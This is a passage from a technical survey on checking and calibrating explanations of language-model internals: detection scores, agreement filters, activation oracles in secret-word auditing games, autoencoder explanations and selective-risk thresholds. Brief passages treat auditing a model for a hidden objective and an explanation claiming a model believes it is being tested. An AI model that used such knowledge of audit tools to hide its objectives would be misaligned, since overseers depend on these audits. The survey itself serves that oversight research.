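How much such a gate excludes depends on the texts without the feature. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The table below assumes that the judge is perfect and that 60% of the activating texts contain "don't stop" and 40% "won't stop". Of the random texts, 1% contain "stop". All the harder texts contain it, but after other words.

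| Label | Score with random texts | Score with harder texts |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With random texts, all three labels pass a threshold of 0.7, and the label that is too broad scores almost as well as the exact one. The harder texts reveal that it is too broad. Scoring is also lenient with real labels. The paper on Kronecker factorization labels one feature "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". This label scored 0.84, though it could apply to a large share of English prose.

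*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels more strictly. It takes the texts for explanation and evaluation from separate articles, and includes up to 50 texts in which a similar feature is active but the target feature is not. Two models from different companies each write labels and test only the other's.

EleutherAI found that a smaller judge gives lower scores to the same labels, so a threshold set with one judge may withhold too much or too little with another. Scores also depend on the test. In *fuzzing*, a variant of detection, the judge sees texts with some words highlighted and decides whether those words activate the feature. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection scores. Detection scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with scores from the older method of predicting the strength of each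 activation. Gates based on different tests would therefore withhold different labels, and none of these scores guarantees that a person would find the label useful.

Detection takes about three times as many tokens as resampling when it tests a label on 200 texts and resampling draws ten labels. In EleutherAI's measurements, judging five texts took about 790 tokens and writing one label took about 990, so the totals are about 32,000 tokens for detection and 10,000 for resampling.

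Detection takes extra computation, but it provides different evidence from the agreement share. If the explainer repeats the same wrong label every time, the agreement share is 1, but the label would do badly on detection if it fails to predict where the feature is active. If the explainer describes a feature correctly in only one run out of ten, a program using the agreement share would withhold the label or show a wrong one, whereas testing all ten labels would identify the correct one. Neither score protects much against broad labels.

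Filtering by detection score can also withhold a correct explanation. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the target model's output than by the texts that activate them. EleutherAI found one that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation but made words such as "her" and "she" more likely to come next. A judge who knows that the feature promotes female pronouns would still struggle to pick out the texts in which it is active. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose strengthening the feature while the target model writes and measuring how much easier it becomes to predict the explanation from the resulting text.

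All of these tests need a feature that is active in some texts and not in others. An activation oracle's answer to "What is the secret word?" describes one set of activations and does not indicate which other texts would produce them. Without a list of candidate answers, the auditor has to rely on the oracle's own probabilities or on repeated answers.

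## Explanations that are stable but wrong

Repeated sampling measures how much an explainer's answers vary, so it cannot detect an error that appears in every sample. Suppose an explainer answers 1,000 questions. On 300 it repeats the right answer nearly every time, on 100 it repeats a wrong answer nearly every time, and on the other 600 it guesses, so its answers vary. A strict threshold on the agreement share removes the guesses and leaves 400 explanations, 100 of which are wrong. Drawing more samples cannot lower this selective risk of 25%.

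The number of stable but wrong answers depends on the task. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the secret-word answers with at least 80% agreement, 5.7% of those kept were wrong. In the arithmetic test by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracles gave the same few numbers whatever the problem, so high agreement there would be very little evidence that an answer was correct.

### Repeated errors in question answering

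A language model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably say so in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be near zero. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with probes that classify an answer as right or wrong from the model's activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models and far outperformed semantic entropy. On standard question sets, the two methods did about equally well. This pattern is expected if semantic entropy misses consistent errors, since a misconception is a wrong answer that the model has learned rather than guessed.

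The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled answers and of judging answers that the researchers supplied rather than ones the model wrote. A probe trained on one question set also scored an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on another, where chance is 0.5. A similar probe on an explainer's activations might catch stable errors, but one trained on secret words could easily fail on other questions.

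*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for questions on which every sampled answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. The paper's precision figures imply that between 14% and 44% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the question set.

To rank the unanimous answers, Ma and colleagues used *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores. Logits of 20 and 15 for two tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0, although the higher pair may come from a subject that the model saw more often in training. If C is a group of answers with the same meaning among n samples, its uncertainty is

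U(C) = −(1/n) · Σ (1/Tᵢ) · Σ z(t), summed over the tokens t of each answer i in C

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i and z(t) is the logit of token t. On unanimous answers this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. That is a modest signal, and semantic entropy was the only baseline. Ordinary token probabilities also differ between unanimous answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using logits. Nobody appears to have tried the score on an explainer.

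### Rebuilt text and vague answers

Text inversion, in which an oracle rebuilds the nearby words and guesses from them, can produce the same error in every sample. Torrielli and colleagues looked for this shortcut in the secret-word game by checking whether wrong answers came from the prompt that the target model had read, as "password" sometimes did. On all four oracles, agreement share and token probability were usually lower for wrong answers from the prompt than for correct answers.

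That result may not carry over to an audit. Unlike the prompts in the game, a chain of reasoning contains many plausible answers, and an oracle that reconstructs the last few lines could give the same one every time.

Bauer and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut through training. They had a language model split a target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also tested how well the original oracle could explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning, and compared it with Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B with about 20 activations and outperformed it with 50. The activations therefore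 seem to add something here, though 2.10 is still a poor score.

Vague answers are the other easy thing to repeat. According to Torrielli and colleagues, Jakkli and colleagues found about half of the oracles' free-text answers too generic to check. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a formal reason why truth alone is too weak a test. If an account is true of an activation, so is every weaker account that follows from it, down to "the model is processing text". The paper therefore defines how informative an account c is:

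I(c) = −log μ(c)

Here μ(c) is the fraction of activations for which c is true. An account that is true of every activation has a value of 0, and one that is true of one in a thousand has a value of 6.9 nats. A high agreement share is of little use if the repeated answer has a value close to 0.

Better training only partly reduces vagueness. Bauer and colleagues' full training recipe raised their chance-adjusted score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205.

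### Labels shared by many features

A label can also be specific, true and stable but apply to more than one feature. The largest public set of human-annotated sparse autoencoder features contains 722 features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and 82.1% of them share their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" belongs to 101 features across 18 layers. On average, a label supplies about 70% of the information needed to identify its feature, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

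People wrote these labels, so the problem isn't limited to machine explainers. An explainer could write "plural nouns" in all ten samples for each of the 101 features and get an agreement share of 1 every time. One feature might respond to plural subjects and another to plurals after a number. The label would be true of both, but a researcher who switches off one of them, expecting the model to stop producing plurals, will probably find that it still does.

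The detection score does not reveal the overlap either, because it tests each feature separately. A label's score stays the same whether one feature has that label or a hundred do. To expose the overlap, a judge would have to use the label to distinguish the feature's texts from those of other features with the same label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to this test by including texts in which a similar feature is active.

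### Telling an explanation from a close rival

Denamganaï tested whether explanations from a natural language autoencoder can separate a true account of an activation from a false one that closely resembles it. Human readers would have been too slow for the number of comparisons, so the autoencoder's own reconstructor took their place. It turned each candidate text c into an activation R(c), and the candidate closer to the real activation h won:

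score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

This should favour the autoencoder, because the reconstructor was trained together with the model that wrote the explanations, and because the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it processed 40 conversations from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. In the easy version, each original explanation was compared with explanations of eight other conversations, and the originals won all 320 comparisons. In the hard version, a language model changed a single claim, for instance from trademark compliance to copyright compliance, and a judge model confirmed that the meaning had changed. The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes chance. With one, two or four changed claims, the original's win rate ranged from 56% to 64%.

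Before any change, the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation was about 22 degrees. The table shows how much each kind of change increased it.

| Change to the explanation | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

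A true paraphrase disturbed the reconstruction about thirty times as much as a false claim did. Denamganaï attributes this to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one activation but never compares a true account of that activation with a false one. A private code between the two halves of the autoencoder is a less likely cause, because when an outside model reworded the explanations, the reconstruction typically moved by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation.

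The experiment is small, with one autoencoder and 35 conversations in the single-claim comparison. Its design also depends on the original explanations being true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the assessed claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were contradicted or unsupported, and this is probably the same autoencoder. If the original claim was already false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and a reader would have no reason to prefer the original. Such pairs may partly explain the near-chance result.

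Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue for a similar conclusion in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still misdescribe what the activation does. One of their examples is the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported this claim by comparing test transcripts with real ones, making prompts more realistic, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test. The explanations changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same changes would have occurred if the activation had encoded only that a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark.

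This suggests that the themes of repeated content are more trustworthy than its details. A wrong theme makes the reconstruction much worse, so training pushes the explainer to get the theme right. Writing "copyright" instead of "trademark" has almost no effect on the reconstruction, so an explainer that habitually writes "copyright" about legal texts could make this mistake in all ten samples. Denamganaï did not draw repeated samples, so how often this happens is unknown.

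### Resampling the data behind a label

Sampling again with a new random seed leaves the explainer's evidence unchanged. For a neuron's label, that evidence is a set of examples, which a researcher can vary. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) does this with the *bootstrap*, which creates a new dataset of the same size by sampling from the original with replacement. Each new dataset repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of them.

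They worked with image models and labelling methods that pick the best match from a fixed list of concepts. The procedure labels the neuron on K resampled datasets and counts how often each concept wins. It then builds a set by adding concepts, most frequent first, until the set accounts for a chosen number of wins. Suppose that over 100 datasets "dog" wins 70 times, "fur" 27 times and "grass" 3 times. If the set must cover at least 95 wins, the reader sees "dog" and "fur".

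The method comes with a guarantee. Let c* be the right concept, and suppose each trial picks it with a probability of at least 1 − p. If the set S accounts for k wins and leaves out c*, then c* can have won at most K − k trials, which is very unlikely when p is small. This gives

P(c* ∈ S) ≥ Σ (K choose i) · (1 − p)ⁱ · pᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = K − k + 1 to K

Yan and colleagues print the bound in two versions that exchange p and 1 − p; the form above follows from their counting argument.

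The value of p depends on the number of examples n, the number of candidate concepts m, and the margin Δ by which the right concept matches the neuron better than any other. If the match is measured by accuracy, their results give

p = 2m · exp(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,000 candidates and a margin of 0.05, p is 0.007 for 10,000 examples. For 2,000 examples, the formula gives a value above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

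The guarantee also defines the right concept as the one on the list that best matches the neuron on data like the original examples, which doesn't rule out a coincidence in that data. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to detect cloudy lungs but actually responds to the markings of a particular hospital. If nearly all the cloudy lungs in the dataset come from that hospital, they will in every resampled dataset too. The bound also assumes the trials are independent, but they all draw on the same original dataset, and an unrepresentative dataset would skew most of them in the same way.

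Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 100 resampled datasets and a required count of 95. The labelling method NetDissect gave concrete and fairly stable concepts. A second method, CLIP-Dissect, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering", but sometimes found a concept that NetDissect missed. The comparison shows that NetDissect is more stable, but it doesn't test which method is right more often.

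The idea should also work for text. A researcher could give the explainer a different selection of activating passages for each of its ten labels. This would take about as much compute as generating ten labels from one selection. A label that depends on a few unusual passages would then tend not to recur, though an overly broad label probably still would.

### Changing, swapping or removing the activation

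The mildest way to change an activation oracle's evidence, the activation itself, is to vary how strongly it is injected. Torrielli and colleagues had found that agreement across five injection strengths ranked answers poorly. It was also badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.40 and 0.65. Those errors and the oracles' accuracy suggest that roughly 73% to 90% of answers agreed on average, so wrong answers often stayed the same when the strength changed.

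Injection strength also affects how good the answers are. Bauer and colleagues found that a stronger injection raised their score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%. If an answer changes at low strength, the answer at normal strength may therefore have been right, and the weaker signal may have caused the error.

A more direct check is to swap in an unrelated activation. If the oracle's answer stays the same, it probably reflects the oracle's general tendencies. Bauer and colleagues used a swap test like this as one of several rewards in an experimental round of training. The training improved some results and worsened others, but the swap test's own effect is unclear because the rewards were combined.

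The test could also serve as a filter. The invented example below compares how often an oracle gives an answer for the real activation with how often it gives that answer for activations from other texts.

| Answer | Share, real activation | Share, other activations | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moon" | 0.75 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| "The text is about law" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| "The model is working through a problem" | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

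The vaguest answer has the highest agreement share and by far the lowest ratio. The ratio is much like Denamganaï's measure of informativeness, but it uses the oracle's own answers in place of the truth. It would be too strict for questions with few possible answers. For example, "positive" may correctly describe a text's sentiment even if the oracle gives that answer for half of all texts.

An ordinary swap does not catch text inversion, because a different text gives the oracle different words to rebuild. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark includes a better test, which gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different earlier contexts. The words at those positions are identical, so a change in the answer has to come from something else in the activations. On this test, they report a significant improvement from their training. But the oracle could still be rebuilding words from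 the earlier context. The secret-word game avoids this problem, because the twenty target models read the same prompts and differ only in their weights.

A researcher can also run the oracle without an activation. Its answers then come only from the question and the oracle's own biases, so an answer that stays the same when the activation is restored deserves little trust. Torrielli and colleagues derived their one-in-twenty baseline by argument and did not run this test.

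Removing the activation shows what the oracle can guess from the question, but not what it could learn from the text. To measure the latter, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with the text in place of the activations, and it performed similarly to the oracle. They ran this comparison once, early in the project, and decline to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, they argue, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, but they would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

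### Comparing different explainers

A habit that belongs to one explainer should show up when another explains the same feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool on this principle and applied it to 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, each explained every feature. A program split the explanations into phrases and grouped phrases with similar meanings. If explainer e wrote pₑ phrases, each of them has a weight of 1/pₑ, so a wordy explainer counts no more than a brief one. With N explainers, the consensus score is

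S = (1/N) · Σ [(Eₖ − 1)/(N − 1)] · Wₖ, summed over the groups k

where Eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k, and Wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in it. Suppose the first explainer writes "apologies" and "customer service", the second "expressions of regret", and the third "apologetic phrases" and "customer support". All three contribute to the apology group, which has a weight of 2 and counts in full. Two contribute to the service group, which has a weight of 1 and counts half. The score is 2.5/3, or 0.83. A phrase that only one explainer wrote adds nothing.

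Kim and colleagues warn that explainers may agree because they share biases, so they also give each explanation a detection score, a fuzzing score, and an *embedding score*, which measures whether the explanation is closer in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to texts that don't. Comparing these scores can help to locate an error. For example, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the explainer identified the right context but not which words matter.

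Researchers then use this evidence and the texts themselves to sort features into five categories, and a classifier extends their judgements to features they have not inspected. The last column below is inferred from the definitions, not measured.

| Category | Meaning | Likely consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations fit the feature's texts | High |
| Missed syntax | They omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | High if all three miss it |
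| Missed context | They omit a shared topic or tone | High if all three miss it |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no common pattern | Low |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | High, as each looks clear by itself |

A threshold on consensus would therefore remove mostly noisy features and let through errors that all three explainers make. The metrics should catch some of these errors but could miss others, because Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote one of the three explanations for each feature and also served as the judge for detection and fuzzing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but expect it to be small, because the judge classifies texts and doesn't rate the quality of explanations.

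Any capable language model can write a label from a list of passages, but checking an activation oracle's answer against another oracle's requires a second oracle trained on the same target model. Qwen3-8B has at least two, the original and Bauer and colleagues' improved version. Because they share a base model, they may also share biases, and nobody appears to have tested whether answers on which they agree are more often right. Two natural language autoencoders initially trained on the same summaries could also agree on the same errors, since Zhang and Turner's experiment with false summaries showed that an autoencoder can inherit errors from its summaries.

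## Setting the threshold for showing an explanation

No score filters out every wrong explanation, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many wrong ones to show to keep more of the right ones. The decision depends on the stakes and on how well the score is calibrated.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct explanation brings the reader a benefit b, a wrong one does harm c, and silence is worth zero. If an explanation has a probability p of being correct, the expected value of showing it is

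p·b − (1 − p)·c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong explanation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, then c = 4b and the threshold is 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 when the harm and benefit are equal, and 0.95 when c = 19b.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best way for a pattern recognition system to reject uncertain cases. In the version in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a classifier should abstain when its expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

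If a researcher has to label withheld features by hand, at a loss of w per feature, the threshold for showing an explanation falls to (c − w)/(b + c). With c = 4b and w = b, the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.8.

A withheld question could also go to a stronger explainer. Pishehvar and colleagues tested this approach in question answering, using entropy to decide which grade-school maths problems to send from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 12 billion. Sending 56% of the problems to the larger model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 37.2% for the small model alone and 48.4% for the large one alone. But they drew ten samples for every problem, which by their estimate made the scheme 39% more expensive than using the large model for every problem. With five samples, some thresholds were cheaper than the large model and at least as accurate.

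The cost rule needs the real probability p, so a poorly calibrated score is a bad substitute. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. An explainer could have one threshold per layer or type of question, each set using its own labelled answers. The errors in the estimated probabilities can be large. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B was right 22% of the time at temperature 0.3, but its accuracy and ECE imply an average agreement share of about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.8 on those shares, the reader would see many wrong answers.

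Costs can also be hard to put into numbers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot disengaging, and lets the user choose a maximum selective risk instead. Such a limit can allow explanations that the cost rule would withhold. Suppose an explainer produces equal numbers of explanations with calibrated scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Showing all of them gives a selective risk of 20%, which meets a 20% limit. The cost rule with c = 4b withholds those that score 0.6, because showing each one would lose b on average.

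### A filter at 80% agreement

In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues' filter required 80% agreement over ten samples. It kept 19.4% of the items and raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%. The table gives these results as counts per 1,000 items and shows their value under the cost rule.

| | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Value if c = b | Value if c = 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 466 | 534 | −68b | −1,670b |
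| At least 80% agreement | 183 | 11 | 172b | 139b |

The filter withholds nearly all of the wrong answers and about 280 of the right ones. The estimate of 280 is approximate because it uses the accuracy of single answers, 46.6%, while the filter applies to the most common of ten answers, which may be right more or less often. On the original oracle for Qwen3-8B, a vote over ten samples at temperature 1.0 was about four points less accurate than greedy decoding. With a similar gap here, the filter would withhold about 240 right answers.

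By these counts, the filter is better than showing everything if a wrong explanation does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, and better than showing nothing if it does less than about 16 times as much. Within that range, another threshold might do better. For instance, if the harm and the good are equal (c = b), the rule for weighing them gives a threshold of 0.5.

Bauer and colleagues plot precision against coverage for a range of thresholds and report this one point. They do not say whether they chose the threshold on separate items or how many items they used. Ten samples allow only ten different thresholds, which left little room to pick a flattering one by accident unless the test was small. The 94.3% is best read as the precision on those items, and an auditor who uses the same threshold should expect a different precision on other questions.

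### Tuning the temperature on a few labels

Torrielli and colleagues propose a rule for finding a temperature at which the agreement share is well calibrated, using only a few labelled secret words. The experimenter samples answers for those words at several temperatures and chooses the one at which the average share is closest to the accuracy. For example, if accuracy is about 0.42 at every temperature, and the average share is 0.63 at temperature 0.7, 0.51 at 1.0 and 0.43 at 1.3, the experimenter chooses 1.3.

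To test the rule, they drew labelled words at random 200 times and measured the ECE on the remaining words. With five labelled words, the ECE averaged 0.075 on Qwen3-8B and 0.124 on Gemma-3-27B. They conclude that five words are enough to get close to the best temperature on the grid.

For these two oracles, though, the labels made little difference. On Gemma-3-27B, the default temperature of 1.0 gave an ECE of 0.135, and tuning on ten labelled words only lowered it to 0.122. On Qwen3-8B, 1.0 was the best temperature on the grid, with an ECE of 0.057, so tuning probably made calibration slightly worse. The rule is more useful for oracles such as the one for Gemma-2-9B, whose best temperature was 1.75.

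Even five words also require a lot of sampling. Each word has 300 questions, so if the experimenter uses all of them and samples twenty answers to each, every temperature on the grid takes 30,000 generations. The accuracy estimate is still rough, because accuracy on Qwen3-8B varied so much between words that the average over five has a standard error of about 0.09. Treating the 1,500 questions as independent would understate that error as 0.013.

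An average share equal to the accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. Suppose half of the answers have a share of 0.9 and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have a share of 0.1 and are right 40% of the time. The average share and the accuracy are both 0.5, but the ECE is 0.3. A threshold of 0.8 would give a selective risk of 40%.

### Rescaled scores and new items

With more labels, an experimenter can leave the temperature alone and convert the scores themselves. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, s and t, to the labelled answers:

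p′ = σ(s · logit(p) + t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. If s is positive, the scores keep their order, so the AUROC does not change.

How well the scaling works depends on what the labelled answers have in common with the new ones. Torrielli and colleagues split their data in two ways. In a random split, they fitted the scaling on half the samples and tested it on the other half, so both halves contained all twenty secret words. In a split by word, they fitted it on ten words and tested on the other ten. The table shows the ECE on the test half before and after Platt scaling. The agreement share uses a temperature of 1.0.

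| Oracle | Score | Random split | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Token probability | 0.258 → 0.018 | 0.172 → 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agreement share | 0.067 → 0.024 | 0.061 → 0.094 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Token probability | 0.138 → 0.030 | 0.142 → 0.030 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Agreement share | 0.152 → 0.027 | 0.145 → 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Token probability | 0.046 → 0.026 | 0.072 → 0.101 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Agreement share | 0.178 → 0.010 | 0.225 → 0.099 |
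| Gemma-3-27B | Token probability | 0.152 → 0.021 | 0.184 → 0.040 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Agreement share | 0.136 → 0.020 | 0.123 → 0.035 |

After rescaling, every score is well calibrated on the random split. Even the written number, which is useless for ranking, reaches an ECE of 0.009 on Qwen3-8B, because rescaling replaces it with the average accuracy. On unseen words, rescaled token probabilities on Qwen3-8B still have an ECE of 0.128, about seven times as high as on the random split, and rescaling makes the agreement share less well calibrated.

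The written confidence illustrates the problem, which is that the oracle was more accurate on the ten words used for fitting than on the ten test words. On Qwen3-8B the written confidence was nearly always 100%, so its ECE of 0.691 on the test words implies an accuracy of about 31% there. Accuracy over all twenty words was 41%, so it must have been about 52% on the fitting words. Scaling fitted to those words gives a confidence of about 0.52, which is about 0.21 too high for the test words and close to the measured ECE of 0.219 after scaling.

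The same calculation is consistent with the results for the other oracles. On Qwen3.6-27B, the words used for fitting and the test words were almost equally hard, and the scaling transferred well. On Gemma-3-27B, the fitting words were harder, so the rescaled scores were probably too low on average, which is the safer error for an auditor. Torrielli and colleagues drew the ten words only once, and another draw could turn a good result into a bad one or the reverse.

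A simpler form of scaling, which only divides logit(p) by a constant, lowered the agreement share's ECE for unseen words on Qwen3-8B from 0.061 to 0.033. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE was 0.199 with this method and 0.099 with Platt scaling. An experimenter would need to test both methods on unseen words to know which to use.

An auditor looking for a new secret always faces one that is absent from the labelled data, as in the split by word. The labelled data should therefore be split by whatever will be new in use, such as the secret, the feature, the layer or the target model, for both the scaling and the threshold. If an experimenter chooses a threshold on some questions about a secret word and measures its precision on other questions about the same word, the measured precision mostly reflects how hard that word is.

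Small labelled sets can also make a useless score look useful. In an early test by Pishehvar and colleagues on 15 questions, entropy combined with token probability predicted which questions to pass to the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63. With 100 questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.53.

### Thresholds with guarantees

Labelled answers can also provide an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose an experimenter fixes the threshold in advance and then labels n explanations that pass it, of which e are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact limit, B, which is the solution of

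Σ (n choose j) · Bʲ · (1 − B)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to e

The true selective risk exceeds B with a probability of at most δ. If none of 60 shown explanations is wrong, only the first term remains, and for 95% confidence

(1 − B)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so B = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If 60 explanations in a row are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the explainer's error rate is 4.9%. A single error among the 60 raises that limit to 7.7%.

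For the filter at 80% agreement, the limit also depends heavily on the missing item count. It would be about 9% if Bauer and colleagues tested 1,000 items (11 errors among 194 shown answers), but about 23% if they tested 100 (one error among 19).

These limits don't hold if the experimenter uses the same labels to choose the threshold, because a threshold can look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts m labelled examples by score and runs a binary search for the threshold that shows the most examples while keeping B under the target. The search tries about log₂ m thresholds, so the procedure divides δ by that number, rounded up, to account for the chance that one of them looks good by luck.

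With 300 labelled explanations, the search takes nine steps, so δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0056. If the chosen threshold shows 60 of them without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 8.3%, compared with 4.9% at δ = 0.05. To get the limit under 5%, the experimenter would need 102 shown explanations without an error, which requires about 510 labelled explanations at a coverage of 20%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers. They used about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and required an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier then classified 85% of new images and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

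The guarantee requires examples that are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Examples in the secret-word game are not independent, because questions about one word share a target model. In the extreme case where the oracle is either always right or always wrong about a word, 60 correct answers about three words count as only three independent successes, and the limit rises from 4.9% to 63%.

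*Conformal* methods need a slightly weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled examples and the new one is equally likely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies a conformal method to repeated answers. For each question, a language model counts how many of the other sampled answers match each answer. The answer with the most matches becomes the candidate, and its count is the score, much like an agreement share.

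For a threshold λ, let L(λ) be the fraction of the n labelled questions on which the method would show a wrong answer. It picks the lowest threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) · L(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance of showing a wrong answer to a new question is then at most α, averaged over possible sets of labelled questions. With α = 0.05 and 99 labelled questions, the threshold may let through wrong answers to at most four of them.

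This limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines, so it is weaker than a limit on selective risk. At 20% coverage, a system that shows wrong answers to 5% of all questions has a selective risk of 25%. The filter at 80% agreement shows wrong answers to 1.1% of all questions and has a selective risk of 5.7%. Selective risk is the figure that matters to a reader who sees only the explanations that pass.

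The method can't fix a score that fails to separate right from wrong answers, but it will withhold more answers. Suppose an explainer gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 10% of questions. Any threshold that shows unanimous answers will then show wrong answers on at least 10% of questions, so with α = 0.05 and enough labels, the method will usually show nothing.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a version that holds with high probability for a single set of labels. For 95% confidence, it splits the labelled data into three parts, computes a threshold on each and uses the strictest. It guarantees a limit of about 2.7 times α.

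*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) extends the conformal approach to explanations, but defines an explanation as a set of important words in a question. A language model gives each word an importance score, and the method keeps words above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off with the same formula, but L(λ) is now the average fraction of the words marked by human annotators that the set misses. This guarantees that the set contains, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of the marked words.

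This guarantee is not enough to decide whether to show an explanation. A set containing every word in the question would satisfy it, and the marked words are those that people found essential, which may not be the ones the model used. Li and Huai tested risk levels of 0.45 and 0.8, and even the stricter level lets the set miss almost half of the marked words. They also offer a version that tolerates a limited number of synonym swaps in the question, because typing errors and odd phrasing can break exchangeability. The guarantee does not cover an auditor's move from practice secrets to a real hidden objective, which changes far more than a few words.

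### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to decline instead of applying a threshold afterwards. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on factual questions, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each trained model has a fixed coverage, so they set the competing method's threshold to match it before comparing selective risk.

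At a fixed coverage, a method can lower the risk by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The paper separates the two with an exact formula:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

c is the coverage, and r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the fraction of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model is wrong half the time and the method answers half the questions. If 85% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, the risk is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If training also corrects a net 5% of the answers shown, the risk falls to 0.10.

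TruthRL, the strongest of the trained methods, rewards a correct answer with +1, a wrong one with −1 and an abstention with 0. It had a lower risk than a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy. The two were almost equally good at choosing what to withhold (G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy), and TruthRL's advantage came from better answers (G_ans averaged 5.1%).

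Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly, and then applied a threshold to the output of a probe that predicts errors from each model's activations. The table shows the average selective risk over nine combinations of model and question set. Each row has a different coverage, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Entropy threshold, original model | Probe threshold, model trained for accuracy |
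|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

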